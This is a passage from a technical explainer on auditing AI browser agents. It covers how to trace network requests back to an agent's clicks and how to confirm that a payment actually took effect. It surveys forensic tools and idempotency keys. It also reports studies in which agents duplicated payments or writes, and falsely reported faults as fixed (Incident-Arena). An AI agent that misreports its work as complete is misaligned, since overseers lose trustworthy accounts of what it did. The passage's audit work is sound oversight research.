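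The last row comes from Puppeteer's code in Chromium's repository, which sets `userGesture: true` whenever it runs a script in the page. The claim that this also sets `hasUserGesture` on the resulting request is an inference. Chromium also treats an artificial activation as real if it comes soon enough after a real interaction in the browser. An earlier Chromium fix concerned a related flag that was true after a test submitted a form with JavaScript, although the developers expected it to be false.

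The flag therefore cannot distinguish an agent from a person, and a true value doesn't prove that a particular click caused the request. A true value may still provide some evidence when an HTML form sent the payment and there is no call stack. Before relying on the flag, a team should click a harmless button the same way the agent does and see what the flag shows.

### JSgraph

A log of each time a button's code runs can distinguish two clicks on the same button, which a call stack can't. *JSgraph* (Li, Vadrevu and colleagues, 2018) presents a modified version of Chromium that keeps such a log. The modified browser has recording code between Blink, the part of Chromium that builds and draws pages, and V8, the part that runs JavaScript. Almost everything a script does to a page passes between the two.

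If the payment page used `XMLHttpRequest`, JSgraph would record the payment in these steps:

1. As the page loads, JSgraph gives the payment script a number and saves its source code. It also logs that the script registered a function for clicks on "Confirm".
2. When the agent clicks, it logs the event, the mouse position and the start of the function.
3. The function sends the payment. JSgraph logs the address and headers, and then the end of the function.
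4. When the response arrives, JSgraph logs the function that handles it and the timer that this function sets.
5. Two seconds later, it logs the timer's function and the status check.

A page's scripts normally run one at a time in a tab, so JSgraph can attribute everything that happens between the start and end of a function to that run. If the agent clicked twice, the log would contain two runs of the function, each with its own payment request.

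A separate program turns the log into a graph. The investigator picks an event, such as the payment request, and traces it back to its causes or forward to its effects. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a film-streaming site that led visitors to a fake Flash update. The page contained 121 scripts with more than 6.2 MB of code. The backward graph reduced this to a short chain in which pressing the mouse button created a hidden frame, a script in the frame opened a new window, and that window led to the download. On the fake update page, a click also set a one-second timer. The forward graph connected the timer to the click, which is the kind of link needed for the status check.

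The method can fail when a timer sends the request. Li and colleagues also reproduced an attack in which a script saves each key a visitor types into a fake Facebook login, and a timer that runs every 200 milliseconds sends the saved keys out in the address of an image. The graph links the image request to the timer, and the timer to the script, but it does not link the request to the keystroke. Li and colleagues made that last connection by reading the image's address. If a payment site queued each confirmed payment and used a repeating timer to send it, JSgraph would likewise trace POST /api/payments to the timer and not to the click.

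JSgraph slowed the median page load by 3.2% on 1,000 popular websites, and by 3.9% when people browsed ten popular sites on an Android tablet. In the slowest 5% of cases, the delay was at least 7.4% and 8.2% respectively. JSgraph also slowed JavaScript execution by a median of 6.8% to 10.2% across three experiments. On Linux, active browsing produced 0.74 MB of compressed logs per minute. At eight hours a day for 262 working days, that would be about 93 GB a year for each user, more than the 84 GB that Li and colleagues calculate.

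This overhead would be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but the software is out of date. JSgraph's published instructions require Ubuntu 14, Python 2.7 and Chromium 48, which is too old to use safely for banking. Li and colleagues expected that moving JSgraph to newer versions of Chromium would mostly take engineering time. The updated tool would have to cover every current way of sending a request, including `fetch`, and keep separate records for service workers. Their three attack cases show that the method works on selected examples, but they don't give an error rate, and none involved a browser agent.

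### Identifiers that travel with the request

With an explicit identifier, nobody has to reconstruct the link afterwards. The W3C's Trace Context standard defines a header for this purpose, called `traceparent`. On the payment request it might look like this:

```http
traceparent: 00-7c3e9a51d0b24f8896e1a5c2f47d3b60-51b8e2c09f7a4d36-01
```

The first two characters give the version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for everything that follows from one starting point. The next 16 identify the step that sent this request. The last two are flags, one of which shows whether the sender may have recorded the trace.

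OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for monitoring software, can create these headers in the browser. One add-on starts a trace when a click runs an event handler, and another puts the trace identifier into requests that the handler sends. The payment and the status check would then have the same identifier, but the timed poll would not if its timer started outside the click's trace. If the payment company's server writes the identifier to its logs and passes it to the job that sends emails, the identifier also links the click to the email 41 seconds later, which none of the browser-based methods can do.

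This works well when a company sends its agent to a website that it also runs. It seldom works on somebody else's site, because the site's developers have to install the add-ons and its owner has to give the investigator access to the server's logs. Many servers also discard trace headers from outside or start a new trace when a request arrives, because their operators have no reason to trust an identifier from a visitor's browser.

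Tracking can also fail inside the browser. OpenTelemetry relies on a library called Zone.js to follow a click through timers and responses, but Zone.js can't follow it through JavaScript's built-in `async` and `await` unless developers convert that code to an older form. Scripts also can't add a custom header to an ordinary HTML form submission, a beacon or a WebSocket message.

A recorder can add headers without the site's help by using the DevTools protocol's `setExtraHTTPHeaders` command, but the command applies to every request from the page. If the recorder added `X-Agent-Action: 17` just before the click and removed it 1.5 seconds later, the timed poll would wrongly get the header and the status check would wrongly miss it. The time window makes the same mistakes, but readers could mistake the header for proof that the click caused the request.

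It is more accurate to pause each request and add the header only if the call stack leads back to the click. The header is then no stronger evidence than the call stack, but it lets the company's proxy log the link. The proxy can remove the header before forwarding the request to the payment site.

Adding a header can cause requests to other companies' servers to fail. When a page's script adds `traceparent` to such a request, the browser first checks whether the server allows the header. If the server doesn't, the browser blocks the request, which could stop a payment that the header was meant to help record. A team should test any added header on a harmless request first.

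### Repeating one click at a time

A controlled test can show what a button does, even when the original recording has no call stacks. A tester clicks the button on a test page while nothing else is happening, then compares the resulting requests with those in the original log.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, built a probe that tests clicks this way. Their purpose was to grade how accurately AI models click. Benchmarks usually count a click as correct only if it lands inside a box drawn around one element, although another link or a label may do the same thing. The probe executes the click and checks its outcome:

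1. It opens the page in Chromium, holds the mouse over a point for 120 milliseconds and records the page's state.
2. It clicks and waits at least 250 milliseconds. It then waits up to 1.5 seconds longer for requests that started after the click to finish.
3. During this time, it aborts any navigation of the main page and any request that does not use GET, so that these do not reach the server.
4. It records the page again and assigns the first outcome that applies from a fixed list: a navigation, a new window, a request other than GET, a dialog, a visible change or no effect.
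5. If the click had an effect, it reloads the page before the next one.

Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on two applications they hosted themselves. On Gitea, a site for sharing code, it made about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 pages. On a shop built with the Oscar framework, it made about 700 per page. They then repeated the clicks at a random 10% of the points on each page after a fresh load. The outcome was the same for 97.9% of these on Gitea and 99.8% on Oscar, averaged over pages. The figure for the least consistent Gitea page was 80.9%, and most of the less consistent pages contained a comment editor. The Oscar figure covers 56 of 60 pages because the other four timed out.

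The probe records the same outcome for some actions that an investigator would want to distinguish. On one Gitea page, the "Delete" links for three labels all opened the same confirmation dialog. For form submissions, the probe records field names but not values, so an ordinary form that paid €480 would look the same as one that paid €840. The probe can also miss an effect. On one page, clicking a search field changed nothing because the field already had focus when the page loaded. The waiting rule ignores WebSockets and other long-lived connections, and a payment message sent over one would not be among the listed outcomes.

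On a copy of the payment page, the probe would intercept POST /api/payments and abort it. It would not record the status check, because without a response there is no pay_731 to check, and the probe's maximum wait of 1.75 seconds would end too early anyway. If the analytics script sends a POST for every click, every working button on the page would appear to send a request until somebody filtered out the analytics requests.

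Yuan and colleagues did not test the probe for audits, so this use is an inference from how it works. The probe also needs care on a live site because it lets a script's GET requests through, and some sites change data in response to them. In the Oscar test, additional software on the server undid every database change. An expired login can also spoil the results. In one run on Gitea, the probe's session had ended and 52% of the reference clicks had a different outcome than before, so the researchers discarded that run and repeated it.

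In their results for Gitea, 15.1% of the 4,970 working elements had the same outcome as another element on the page, so a request often does not reveal which element the agent clicked. For 2.6% of the working elements, at least a tenth of the area inside the element's box did nothing, so a log that places a click inside a button's outline does not prove that the button responded.

### Overlapping actions, queues and clocks

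Many agents take several seconds to choose each step, so their actions are spaced out in time. Others send several actions in one batch. Suppose an agent types an amount and clicks "Confirm" half a second later, on a site that saves a draft one second after the last keystroke. The draft request starts half a second after the click, but it was caused by the keystrokes. Because there are several of them, the log format has to allow one request to have more than one cause.

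Waiting for network activity to stop between actions reduces this overlap, but the extra wait changes the agent's behaviour. A page that polls constantly may never stop sending requests. A fixed maximum wait, like the one in the probe, avoids an endless delay.

Queued requests are harder to link to a click. If a service worker holds a form until the connection returns, the agent may have clicked many other things by then. The best evidence is then a value, such as a draft number, that appears both when the page stores the form and when the worker sends it. Without one, the recorder can only compare the contents of the stored form with those of the request.

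Events can be logged in the wrong order when the agent's software and the browser run on different machines, because the machines' clocks may disagree. Suppose the browser's clock is 60 milliseconds behind the agent's. The agent's log puts the click at 10:15:02.000, but the browser's log puts the payment at 10:15:01.980 and the timed poll at 10:15:02.035. A time window that starts at the click would include the poll but exclude the payment, which seems to precede the click.

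The agent's software can measure the difference by asking the browser for its time. If the question leaves at *a*, the answer arrives at *b*, and the browser reports the time *c*, then:

> browser's offset ≈ *c* − (*a* + *b*) / 2

The error is at most half the round trip, (*b* − *a*) / 2. If the question leaves at 10:15:00.000, the answer arrives at 10:15:00.020 and the browser reports 10:14:59.950, the offset is −60 milliseconds, give or take 10. Adding 60 milliseconds to the browser's times puts the payment back at 10:15:02.040, clearly after the click. The analytics message at 8 milliseconds is still within the margin of error. Recording the click with a listener in the page as well is better, because the click and the requests then share the browser's clock.

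### Labelling each link

A recorder can combine these methods by using the strongest evidence available for each request:

```text
for each request R, in order of start time:
    if R carries the identifier of one action:
        link R to that action: "very high"
    else if a callback log traces R to one action:
        link R to that action: "high"
    else if R's call stacks lead to an action's handler:
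        if only one earlier action ran that handler:
            link R to that action: "medium"
        else:
            list all of those actions: "low"
    else if R contains a new value from a linked request's response:
        link R to the same action: "medium" at most
    else if R's stacks lead to page-load code, or R recurs while idle:
        mark R "background"
    else if R began within 1.5 s of exactly one action:
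        link R to that action: "low"
    else:
        mark R "unlinked"
```

    if R is "background" or "unlinked" but contains task data:
        mark R "needs review"
```

The "very high" label should apply only to identifiers that the site's own code attached to the action. If the recorder added the header, the link should keep the label of the evidence behind it. The final check is for queued payments. If a repeating timer sends one, the request could look like background traffic, but its body would still contain the supplier and the €480.

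With call stacks and their parent stacks switched on, the example gives these results:

| Request | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics message | The stack leads to the analytics script's click listener | Medium |
| POST /api/payments | The stack leads to the handler for "Confirm" | Medium |
| Timed poll | The parent stack leads to a timer set at page load | Background |
| Status check | The parent stacks lead through the timer to the handler for "Confirm" | Medium |

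A callback log like JSgraph's would raise the three medium labels to high. With only request times and no idle recording, the analytics message, the payment and the poll would all be labeled low, and the status check would be unlinked unless it contained pay_731.

The labels rank the evidence and are not probabilities. To find out how often each label is right, a team can build a test page where it knows the cause of every request, include timers and double clicks, and count the correct links under each label. The team should test with the same agent and browser settings it will use for real payments, because changing how the agent clicks can remove the evidence a label depends on.

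## Can the click be recovered when no browser record survives?

Call stacks and JSgraph's logs are available only if somebody set up the recording before the agent started. If the company first asks about the €480 payment months later, it may have only a list of requests, kept by its own proxy or by the payment site's server. Researchers have built several tools that infer the clicks from such a list.

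Very few of the requests a browser sends come directly from a click. In *You, the Web and Your Device*, Vassio, Drago and colleagues (2018) collected more than 600,000 requests from ten volunteers over three months and compared them with the volunteers' browser histories. About 2% were user actions, and the browsers had sent the rest automatically.

The researchers then trained software to pick out the 2% of requests that came from user actions. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that labeled every request automatic would be right 98% of the time without finding a single user action. Their decision tree found 90.7% of the user actions, and 90.5% of the requests it selected were user actions. The most useful clue was how many later requests listed a given request's address as their referrer, because opening a page makes the browser fetch many other files.

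In this study, a user action is a visit to a page that appears in the browser's history. The click on "Confirm" opens no page, so it would not count as a user action. The decision tree would probably classify POST /api/payments as automatic, because the response is a short identifier that gives the browser nothing more to fetch.

### Replaying the traffic in a browser

ClickMiner uses the recorded pages themselves to work out which requests needed a click. Neasbitt (2015), in *Advancing Cyber Forensics via Record and Replay of User-Browser Interactions*, describes how it loads the recorded traffic into a proxy, connects a browser to that proxy and works through the recording:

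1. The browser opens the first recorded page that has something to click on. It requests the page's images and scripts as usual, and the proxy answers from the recording.
2. ClickMiner waits until the browser has stopped fetching recorded files and the page has stopped changing, usually for 20 seconds. It then assumes that the browser needs a user to do something.
3. It takes the next recorded request that the browser has not yet made.
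4. It searches the open pages for a clickable element with that address. If it finds one, it logs a confirmed click and clicks the element, which takes the browser to the next page.
5. If it finds none, it opens the address directly. If the result is a page with clickable elements, it logs an unconfirmed click, which could be an address that somebody typed. Otherwise it ignores the request.

For ClickMiner's evaluation, 21 people at the University of Georgia browsed websites of their choice in sessions of about 20 minutes, which produced 24 recordings. ClickMiner recovered an average of 90% of the clicks in the recordings made with the browser's cache off, and 82% with the cache on. A browser does not request a page again if it has a stored copy, so some pages were missing from the cache-on recordings.

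ClickMiner's false-positive rates were 0.74% with the cache off and 1.16% with it on. These are shares of all the requests that no click caused, and most recordings had thousands of those, so even these low rates produced many false clicks. ClickMiner reported an average of 44 clicks per recording with the cache off, of which 19 were real, and 46 with it on, of which 17 were real. More than half of the reported clicks never happened. Most of the false ones were unconfirmed clicks, so an investigator can put more trust in the confirmed ones. ClickMiner identified the exact element for just under half of the clicks it got right.

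ClickMiner is still a good way to shorten a log. In one case, a person searching for a video game cheat ended up downloading malware, and ClickMiner reduced 316 requests and responses to a chain of six. An older method that Neasbitt tried on the same recording left 79. It follows the `Referer` headers from page to page and discards requests that came too soon after their page for a person to have reacted.

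ClickMiner would probably miss the payment. The address `/api/payments` is in the page's script, not in the "Confirm" button, so step 4 would find nothing. Step 5 would then ignore the request because its response contains nothing to click on. ClickMiner has a component that tries script-driven elements one by one, but Neasbitt left it off in the evaluation to save time.

### Pages that run on scripts

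On many current sites, a click makes a script fetch data and redraw part of the page without changing the address. *Recovering user-interactions of Rich Internet Applications through replaying of HTTP traces* (Hooshmand et al., 2018) describes D-ForenRIA, a tool for such sites that tries out actions and compares the requests they produce with those in the recorded HTTP trace.

For the payment, a proxy would again stand in for the server, and the browser would rebuild the payment form from the recorded responses. D-ForenRIA lists the elements that respond to a user, including those to which a script added event handlers while the page was loading. Suppose it tries "Cancel" first. The requests don't match the next ones in the recording, so it goes back to the start of the session, repeats the actions it has already identified and tries another element. When it clicks "Confirm", the browser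 sends POST /api/payments, which matches the recording, so D-ForenRIA logs the click and moves on. These trial clicks don't reach the real server, so they cannot send a second payment.

The tool also has ways to deal with details that would otherwise prevent a match:

- **Typed values.** It enters a sample amount, such as 100, and sees that the resulting request differs from the recorded one only in that value. It then repeats the action with 480.
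- **Random values.** If a value in a request differs from the recording, it repeats the action. A value that changes again, such as a timestamp, does not count against the match.
- **Timers.** It runs each of the page's timers once to learn which requests they send. It could therefore attribute the poll at 95 milliseconds to a timer instead of looking for a click.

Trying every element on every page would take too long. D-ForenRIA keeps track of which requests each element produced when last tried and starts with the elements that best fit the next part of the recording. In tests on one recorded session from each of six script-heavy applications, it recovered every action. It carried out an average of 34 events to find each action, compared with 1,720 for an exhaustive search, and took 12.7 seconds instead of about eight minutes. It found 83% of the actions on the first attempt.

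Recovery was perfect partly because of how the sessions were chosen. Members of the research group recorded them and left out actions that D-ForenRIA did not support, such as those where a script encodes the user's input before sending it. The tool also needs a readable recording of one user's session from the beginning, including every response, and it does not support WebSockets. Server logs often lack the response bodies. A decrypting proxy can supply them, and switching off the cache in the agent's browser would keep pages and scripts from going missing from the recording.

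Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the agent clicked, because replay only finds a click that could have produced the traffic. If the agent had sent the same POST /api/payments from a script, D-ForenRIA could match it to "Confirm" and report a click that never happened. Where several buttons send identical requests, D-ForenRIA can list every sequence of actions that fits, but it runs faster if it stops at the first.

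### TESEC

The company that runs the website can prepare for such questions. *TESEC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for a security analyst who finds a malicious file on a server and wants to know which button the attacker used to upload it. The system requires no software on the visitor's computer, where an attacker could tamper with it.

#### Learning what each button sends

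Before releasing a website, developers often test it with scripts that click through its functions. TESEC places a proxy in front of the server during these tests. The testing software signals to the proxy when it starts and stops using each element, so the proxy can save that element's sequence of requests.

TESEC combines the sequences in an Aho-Corasick automaton, which searches for all of them in one pass over the incoming requests. The automaton is a tree. Each path from its root lists the requests of one element, and elements whose sequences begin the same way share the start of a path. Every position also has a fallback link to the longest ending of the current path that is also the beginning of a path in the tree, or to the root if there is none.

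Suppose the tests of the payment site produced three sequences:

- "New payment" sends a request for the list of payees (**F**).
- "Confirm" sends the payment (**P**) and then a status check (**S**).
- "Check status" sends only a status check (**S**).

The agent opens the form and pays, so the server receives F, P and S:

| Request | Movement in the tree | Elements that could have sent it |
|---|---|---|
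| F | From the root to F | "New payment" |
| P | F has no branch for P, so back to the root and on to P | "Confirm" |
| S | From P to P–S | "Confirm" or "Check status" |

The payment has only one candidate, but the status check has two because the fallback link from P–S leads to S, where the path for "Check status" begins. The server tracks each session's position in the tree separately, so other customers' requests do not interfere.

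The timed poll interferes because it reaches the server between P and S. If the tests never recorded the poll, the automaton returns to the root when it arrives. The status check then leads to S instead of P–S, and the only candidate is "Check status", which nobody clicked. The payment would still point to "Confirm". Wang and colleagues propose giving TESEC a list of periodic requests to ignore. They also acknowledge a problem with requests that a page sends in parallel. These can arrive in a different order each time, so the tests would have to cover every possible order.

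TESEC is also supposed to block any request that returns the automaton to the root, on the assumption that the request came from a script and not from the site's interface. This rule would block the poll on the payment site, so a company should try it in log-only mode first.

#### Marking the server's log

The automaton links a request to a button, but an investigation often starts with a change on the server, such as a new file. Operating systems can record such changes in an audit log of system calls. On a busy server, the log mixes entries from many requests, and several entries may have the same timestamp.

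TESEC adds a marker to this log whenever the server starts to process a request. It does this on Linux by making system call number 404. No such call exists, but the audit log still records the attempt and its parameters, one of which holds the current position in the automaton. The analyst goes back from the suspicious entry to the last marker with the same process and thread number. The position in that marker gives the candidate buttons. When a web framework switches between requests within a single thread, TESEC writes a new marker at every switch.

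The marker covers only work done by the process or thread that handles the request. A separate program probably sends the supplier's email, so the site's developers would have to pass the marker along with the queued job to cover it.

#### Accuracy and cost

Wang and colleagues tested TESEC on 12 web applications, five of which contained well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell. On an application built for the experiment, with 500 threads sending requests at once, TESEC linked 122,436 of 122,879 file operations (99.64%) to the right request. It missed the rest because the audit system dropped some entries under heavy load. The experiment measured only the step from a log entry to a request, although the abstract presents the result as the accuracy of tracing an alarm all the way to an interface element.

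Matching by timestamp did far worse on the same application. With 500 threads, it linked 19.9% of the file operations correctly, and 12.8% when each request took a random time of up to five seconds. So a time window that works for one agent's browser can fail on a server with many visitors.

To test how well TESEC traces a request to an element, the researchers ran scripts that acted as five users on four applications for 20 minutes each. On average, TESEC narrowed 74% of requests to one element and 93.75% to at most two (top-2 recall), and it never listed more than four. In separate attack tests, it found the right element for every vulnerability, both in the five vulnerable applications and in three others where the researchers had planted flaws.

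TESEC increased average response time by at most 4.3% and audit log size by at most 4.6%. This overhead is low enough for everyday use, but the company has to rerun the tests after each change to the site. It should keep the old automaton together with the logs from the same period, since a button may send different requests after an update. ClickMiner and D-ForenRIA avoid this problem because the recording contains the pages and scripts as they were at the time.

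A company that can change its site's scripts may do better to attach a trace identifier to each click than to use TESEC, since the identifier also distinguishes two buttons that send the same requests. TESEC is more useful when the company cannot trust the visitor's browser to send the right identifier. TESEC does not help the agent's owner if someone else owns the payment site.

### Do these methods work on AI agents?

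None of the three evaluations included an AI agent. People made ClickMiner's recordings, researchers made D-ForenRIA's, and scripts simulated the visitors in TESEC's. However, the page's code determines which requests follow a click, so an agent that clicks "Confirm" in an ordinary browser should produce the same requests as a person. Matching requests to elements should then work for agents too. But an agent often works in its user's own session, and if the user clicks around the site at the same time, TESEC would track both with a single position in the tree.

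Rules based on human timing are less likely to work for agents. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, compared people, AI agents and simple scripted bots on a test shop. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots. Long pauses could make an agent's clicks easier to separate from automatic requests, but Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter. Agents that batch their actions would also leave much shorter gaps.

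Agents can also make it harder to divide a log into sessions. Analysts of human traffic often start a new session after a 30-minute gap. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, notes that agents can send requests in fast, parallel bursts, which makes a time gap alone unreliable. It groups queries by how closely they follow from one another in meaning, with a maximum gap of ten minutes. A similar approach might separate two tasks that an agent runs at once on a payment site, though payment requests contain much less text to compare.

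Sometimes there is no click to recover. According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent that reads online documentation may leave only one or two requests per session in the server's log. The agent fetches the whole page directly, without clicking or scrolling. A reconstruction tool needs to allow for this, or it may produce a route through the site's menus that the agent never took.

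Repeating the task cannot reliably replace reconstruction either. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can tell agents apart, ran each agent 30 times on the same task because an agent's path varies from one run to the next. If the company gave its agent the supplier's invoice again on a test copy of the site, the agent might click different buttons than it did the first time.

Most recent studies of agent traffic examine what an observer can learn without decrypting it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of their encrypted traffic, and that these can reveal which agent somebody is using. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patterns also reveal what an agent is doing. They recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, divided the traffic into steps and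 sorted the steps into 47 kinds, such as searching or writing code.

Eight existing methods then predicted the kind of each step from the size, direction and timing of the data. They were right for 35.5% to 46.2% of the steps, compared with about 25% for answering "search" every time. The methods did best on common steps. The ten most frequent kinds made up 72% of the test steps but at least 91% of each method's correct answers.

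These results are well above chance but too weak to establish that a particular action occurred, and the categories are much broader than a click on a named button. Encrypted traffic might show that the agent sent a small amount of data to the payment site at 10:15:02, but it would not show the payment amount, because a request to pay €480 is the same length as one to pay €840.

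## How can one tell that the server carried the action out?

Linking POST /api/payments to the click on "Confirm" establishes which action sent the request, but not that the supplier was paid. That depends on four separate facts:

1. The browser sent the request.
2. The server received it.
3. The server accepted it, meaning that it checked the request and took on the work.
4. The effect happened, so €480 left the company's account for the supplier's.

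An action can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The connection can fail before the request reaches the server, the server can reject a request it receives, and a bank can refuse a payment that the payment site has already accepted.

### Which evidence supports which fact?

A server confirmation is evidence from the service, such as a response, receipt or order number, that it accepted or completed an action. A read-back is a separate query made after the action to check whether the stored data changed.

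| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the browser log, with no response | The browser tried to send it | It may never have arrived |
| Response with any status | Something received the request | A service worker or an intermediate server may have answered |
| Status 202 | The server accepted the request | The work may fail later |
| New identifier in the response body | The server created a record | The record may describe a payment that is still pending |
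| Confirmation page | Acceptance, if the text came from the server | The page's script may display it regardless |
| Receipt email | The service's software reached the step that sends the email | That step may come before the money moves |
| Webhook | The service reported an event, such as a completed payment | The message may be late, repeated or forged |
| Read-back | The stored data at the time of the query | The data may change again, and the query may miss other effects |

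A webhook is a message that a service sends to another system when something happens. For example, the payment site could send one to the company's accounting software. *API idempotency*, a guide from the payment company Adyen, recommends webhooks for keeping track of responses that go missing after a timeout. Webhooks don't pass through the agent's browser, so a lost connection there does not affect them. The receiving system should check each webhook's signature, because anyone who knows the system's address could send a false one.

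For the €480 payment, the response at 310 milliseconds establishes the first three facts if it came from the server rather than a service worker. A proxy log can show which one sent it. Neither status 202 nor pay_731 shows that any money moved.

The status check at 2.3 seconds could establish the fourth fact, depending on its response body. If the body contains `"status": "processing"`, the question is still open. The email to the supplier at 41 seconds is better evidence if it confirms a completed payment than if it announces one that is on its way. Even a status of "completed" is only the payment site's own record, so the company has to check its bank statement to confirm that the money left, and only the supplier's bank can confirm that it arrived.

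### Signals that look like success

A response can have status 200 while its body reports a failure. GraphQL sites often work this way. If the payment exceeded a daily limit, the server could return this with status 200:

```json
{
  "data": {"createPayment": null},
  "errors": [{"message": "Daily limit exceeded"}]
}
```

If a server returns a success status for a declined payment, a recorder that saves only the status will count it as a payment. The recorder should also save the response body and check it for fields such as `errors`, `success` or `declined`. The field names vary between sites, so someone has to trigger a harmless error on each site to see how it reports one.

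By design, status 202 does not indicate whether the action will succeed. The program that later picks up the queued job might find that the account lacks the money, or it might crash. By then the HTTP exchange is over, so the server cannot change the 202. It can report the failure only through another channel, such as a later status check, an email or a webhook.

Some pages show success before the server has responded. Developers call this an optimistic update and use it to make a site feel faster. When somebody archives a message, for example, the page's script immediately removes it from the list and sends the request in the background. If the request fails, the script should put the message back, but by then an agent may have taken its screenshot and left. An investigator can detect this by comparing when the success notice appeared with when the response arrived. A notice that appeared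 first cannot be evidence of what the response contained.

Clicking "Send" doesn't always send an email immediately, because some sites delay sending. Gmail, for example, lets users take back an email for up to 30 seconds after the click. On some sites the countdown runs in the page, so the browser sends nothing until it ends, and closing the tab early may cancel the message. On others the browser sends the request at once and the server delays the email. Clicking "Undo" then sends a second request that cancels the first, so the investigator should look for a cancellation before counting the email as sent.

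The automation software can also report success too early. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested this with Playwright MCP on a page that waited five seconds after a click before writing to a database. In all three trials, Playwright reported a successful click while the database was still empty, and the new record appeared later. The report was accurate because it covered only the click, but an agent that treats it as proof of a saved record will sometimes be mistaken.

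### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the connection had failed at 200 milliseconds, before the response arrived. The browser log would contain the payment request and an error whether the request never reached the server, the server stopped partway through the work, or the server finished and its response was lost. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by another payment company, describes the same problem. The program that sent the request can't determine whether the operation succeeded, or therefore whether it is safe to try again.

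Li compared three ways to proceed when the server has completed a write but its reply is lost. Each test then required a second, different write, and each rule had nine runs:

| Rule | Finished correctly | Finished with wrong data | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first write and carry on | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait for the original reply | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeat only where analysis shows that it cannot disturb the second write | 6 | 0 | 3 |

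The three wrong results show that repeating a request can cause damage even if it creates no duplicate. They are not an estimate of how often this happens, because Li chose cases that would produce conflicts.

A delayed first attempt can cause the same damage. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's account number, gets no response and repeats the change. It then learns that the number was wrong and corrects it. If the first request was only delayed, it can now arrive and restore the wrong number. Li produced this kind of late overwrite in a document database in three of six runs that had no protection against it. The log would end with the correction and a successful response, but the stored number would be wrong.

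### How idempotency keys prevent a second payment

An idempotency key is a unique value that a program attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. A payment request with one might begin like this:

```http
POST /api/payments
Idempotency-Key: 6f1c2a9e-58d4-4b07-9c3e-d2a7f0b81e65
```

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how the company handles them. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the status code and body of the first request with a given key, once it has begun to carry the request out. It then treats later requests as follows:

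| Later request | What Stripe does |
|---|---|
| Same key and same contents | Returns the saved response, even if that was a 500 error |
| Same key, but €840 instead of €480 | Returns an error |
| Same key, after Stripe has removed it from its records | Treats it as a new request, so it could pay again |
| New key | Treats it as a new request, so it could pay again |

Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours. It saves no result if the first request with a key fails validation or conflicts with another request running at the same time, so that request can be retried with the same key.

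Because the 500 error is saved, repeating the request with the same key is safe but returns the same error each time, which gives no new information about what happened. In version 2, Stripe instead tries to complete failed or partly failed work and returns an updated response, or an error explaining why the work cannot succeed. Repeating a request with a valid key does not carry out a successful payment again in either version.

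The program that calls Stripe's interface, often a company's server, creates the key. Whether the key prevents a double payment after two clicks on "Confirm" depends on when the payment site creates it. If the site creates one key when it loads the form, both clicks send the same key and the second response should contain pay_731 again. If it creates a new key for each click, the server treats them as two separate payments, and the company pays €960. Reloading the form may also produce a new key.

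If two POST requests in a HAR file have the same idempotency key and the server returned the same identifier for both, they probably made one payment. If the keys differ and the server returned different identifiers, such as pay_731 and pay_732, they probably made two. If there are no keys, the identifiers are the better clue, although some servers recognise repeats by comparing the payee, amount and time.

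*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often AI agents repeat an action that has already taken effect. Leading models were told to act exactly once. When the confirmation of a write was lost but an immediate read-back could reveal the outcome, they duplicated only 0.5% of writes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the effect in 56% of runs. The effect was also duplicated in 74% of runs where the network delivered a request twice, though the agent may have sent only one.

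Li also proved that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one payment unless there is a limit on how long a request can be delayed. When a read-back finds no payment, the first request may have been lost or may only be late. The agent has to send another if the first was lost, or the supplier will never be paid, but sending another when the first is only late pays the supplier twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows when a late request can no longer arrive. In Li's tests with occasional very long delays, offering a key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, a better result than even an hour of waiting per run.

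### Reading the stored data back

A read-back of the payment could take place in four steps:

1. Before the click, list the payments to the supplier and save the result.
2. After the response, request the record for pay_731 and compare its amount, payee and status with the instruction.
3. Repeat the query until the status is final or a set time has passed.
4. List the payments again and check that there is exactly one new one.

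The last step matters because a query for pay_731 would not reveal pay_732.

The best check is to read the result through a separate session or the service's API, which lets programs request data directly. The agent's own page may be showing old data or an optimistic update, a change displayed before the server confirms it. Some sites also keep shopping carts and drafts in the browser's storage, where they survive a reload without reaching the server. *WebPageBench* stores its baskets and favourites this way, so they would not appear in a second browser session. If a saved order appears in the agent's browser but not in a fresh session, it may exist only in the agent's browser.

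For a separate check, the company needs another login or an API key, preferably read-only, and not every service offers one. Checking every ten seconds for a minute adds six requests to each payment, which could be a problem on a site that limits requests. A careless check can also change data, for example by opening an unread email and marking it as read.

The result also depends on how soon one checks, because large services often answer queries from copies of their database that lag slightly behind the original. If a payment is missing from the list after one second, that is only weak evidence that the server did nothing. If it does appear, that is strong evidence that the server created it.

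A correct reading can also go out of date within a second. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken systems, an outside process restored a database fault about once per second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after its test write succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. A second check a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem. For a payment that a bank can still reject, the second check may have to wait until the next day.

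A read-back cannot show some effects, however long one waits. It can show that the payment site marked the supplier's email as sent, but not whether anyone received it. It also cannot show what other systems did with a webhook, or that somebody changed a record and changed it back between two readings. If a request for a deleted customer record returns status 404, the service may have erased the record, hidden it or withdrawn the reader's permission to see it.

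### Comparing all the data before and after

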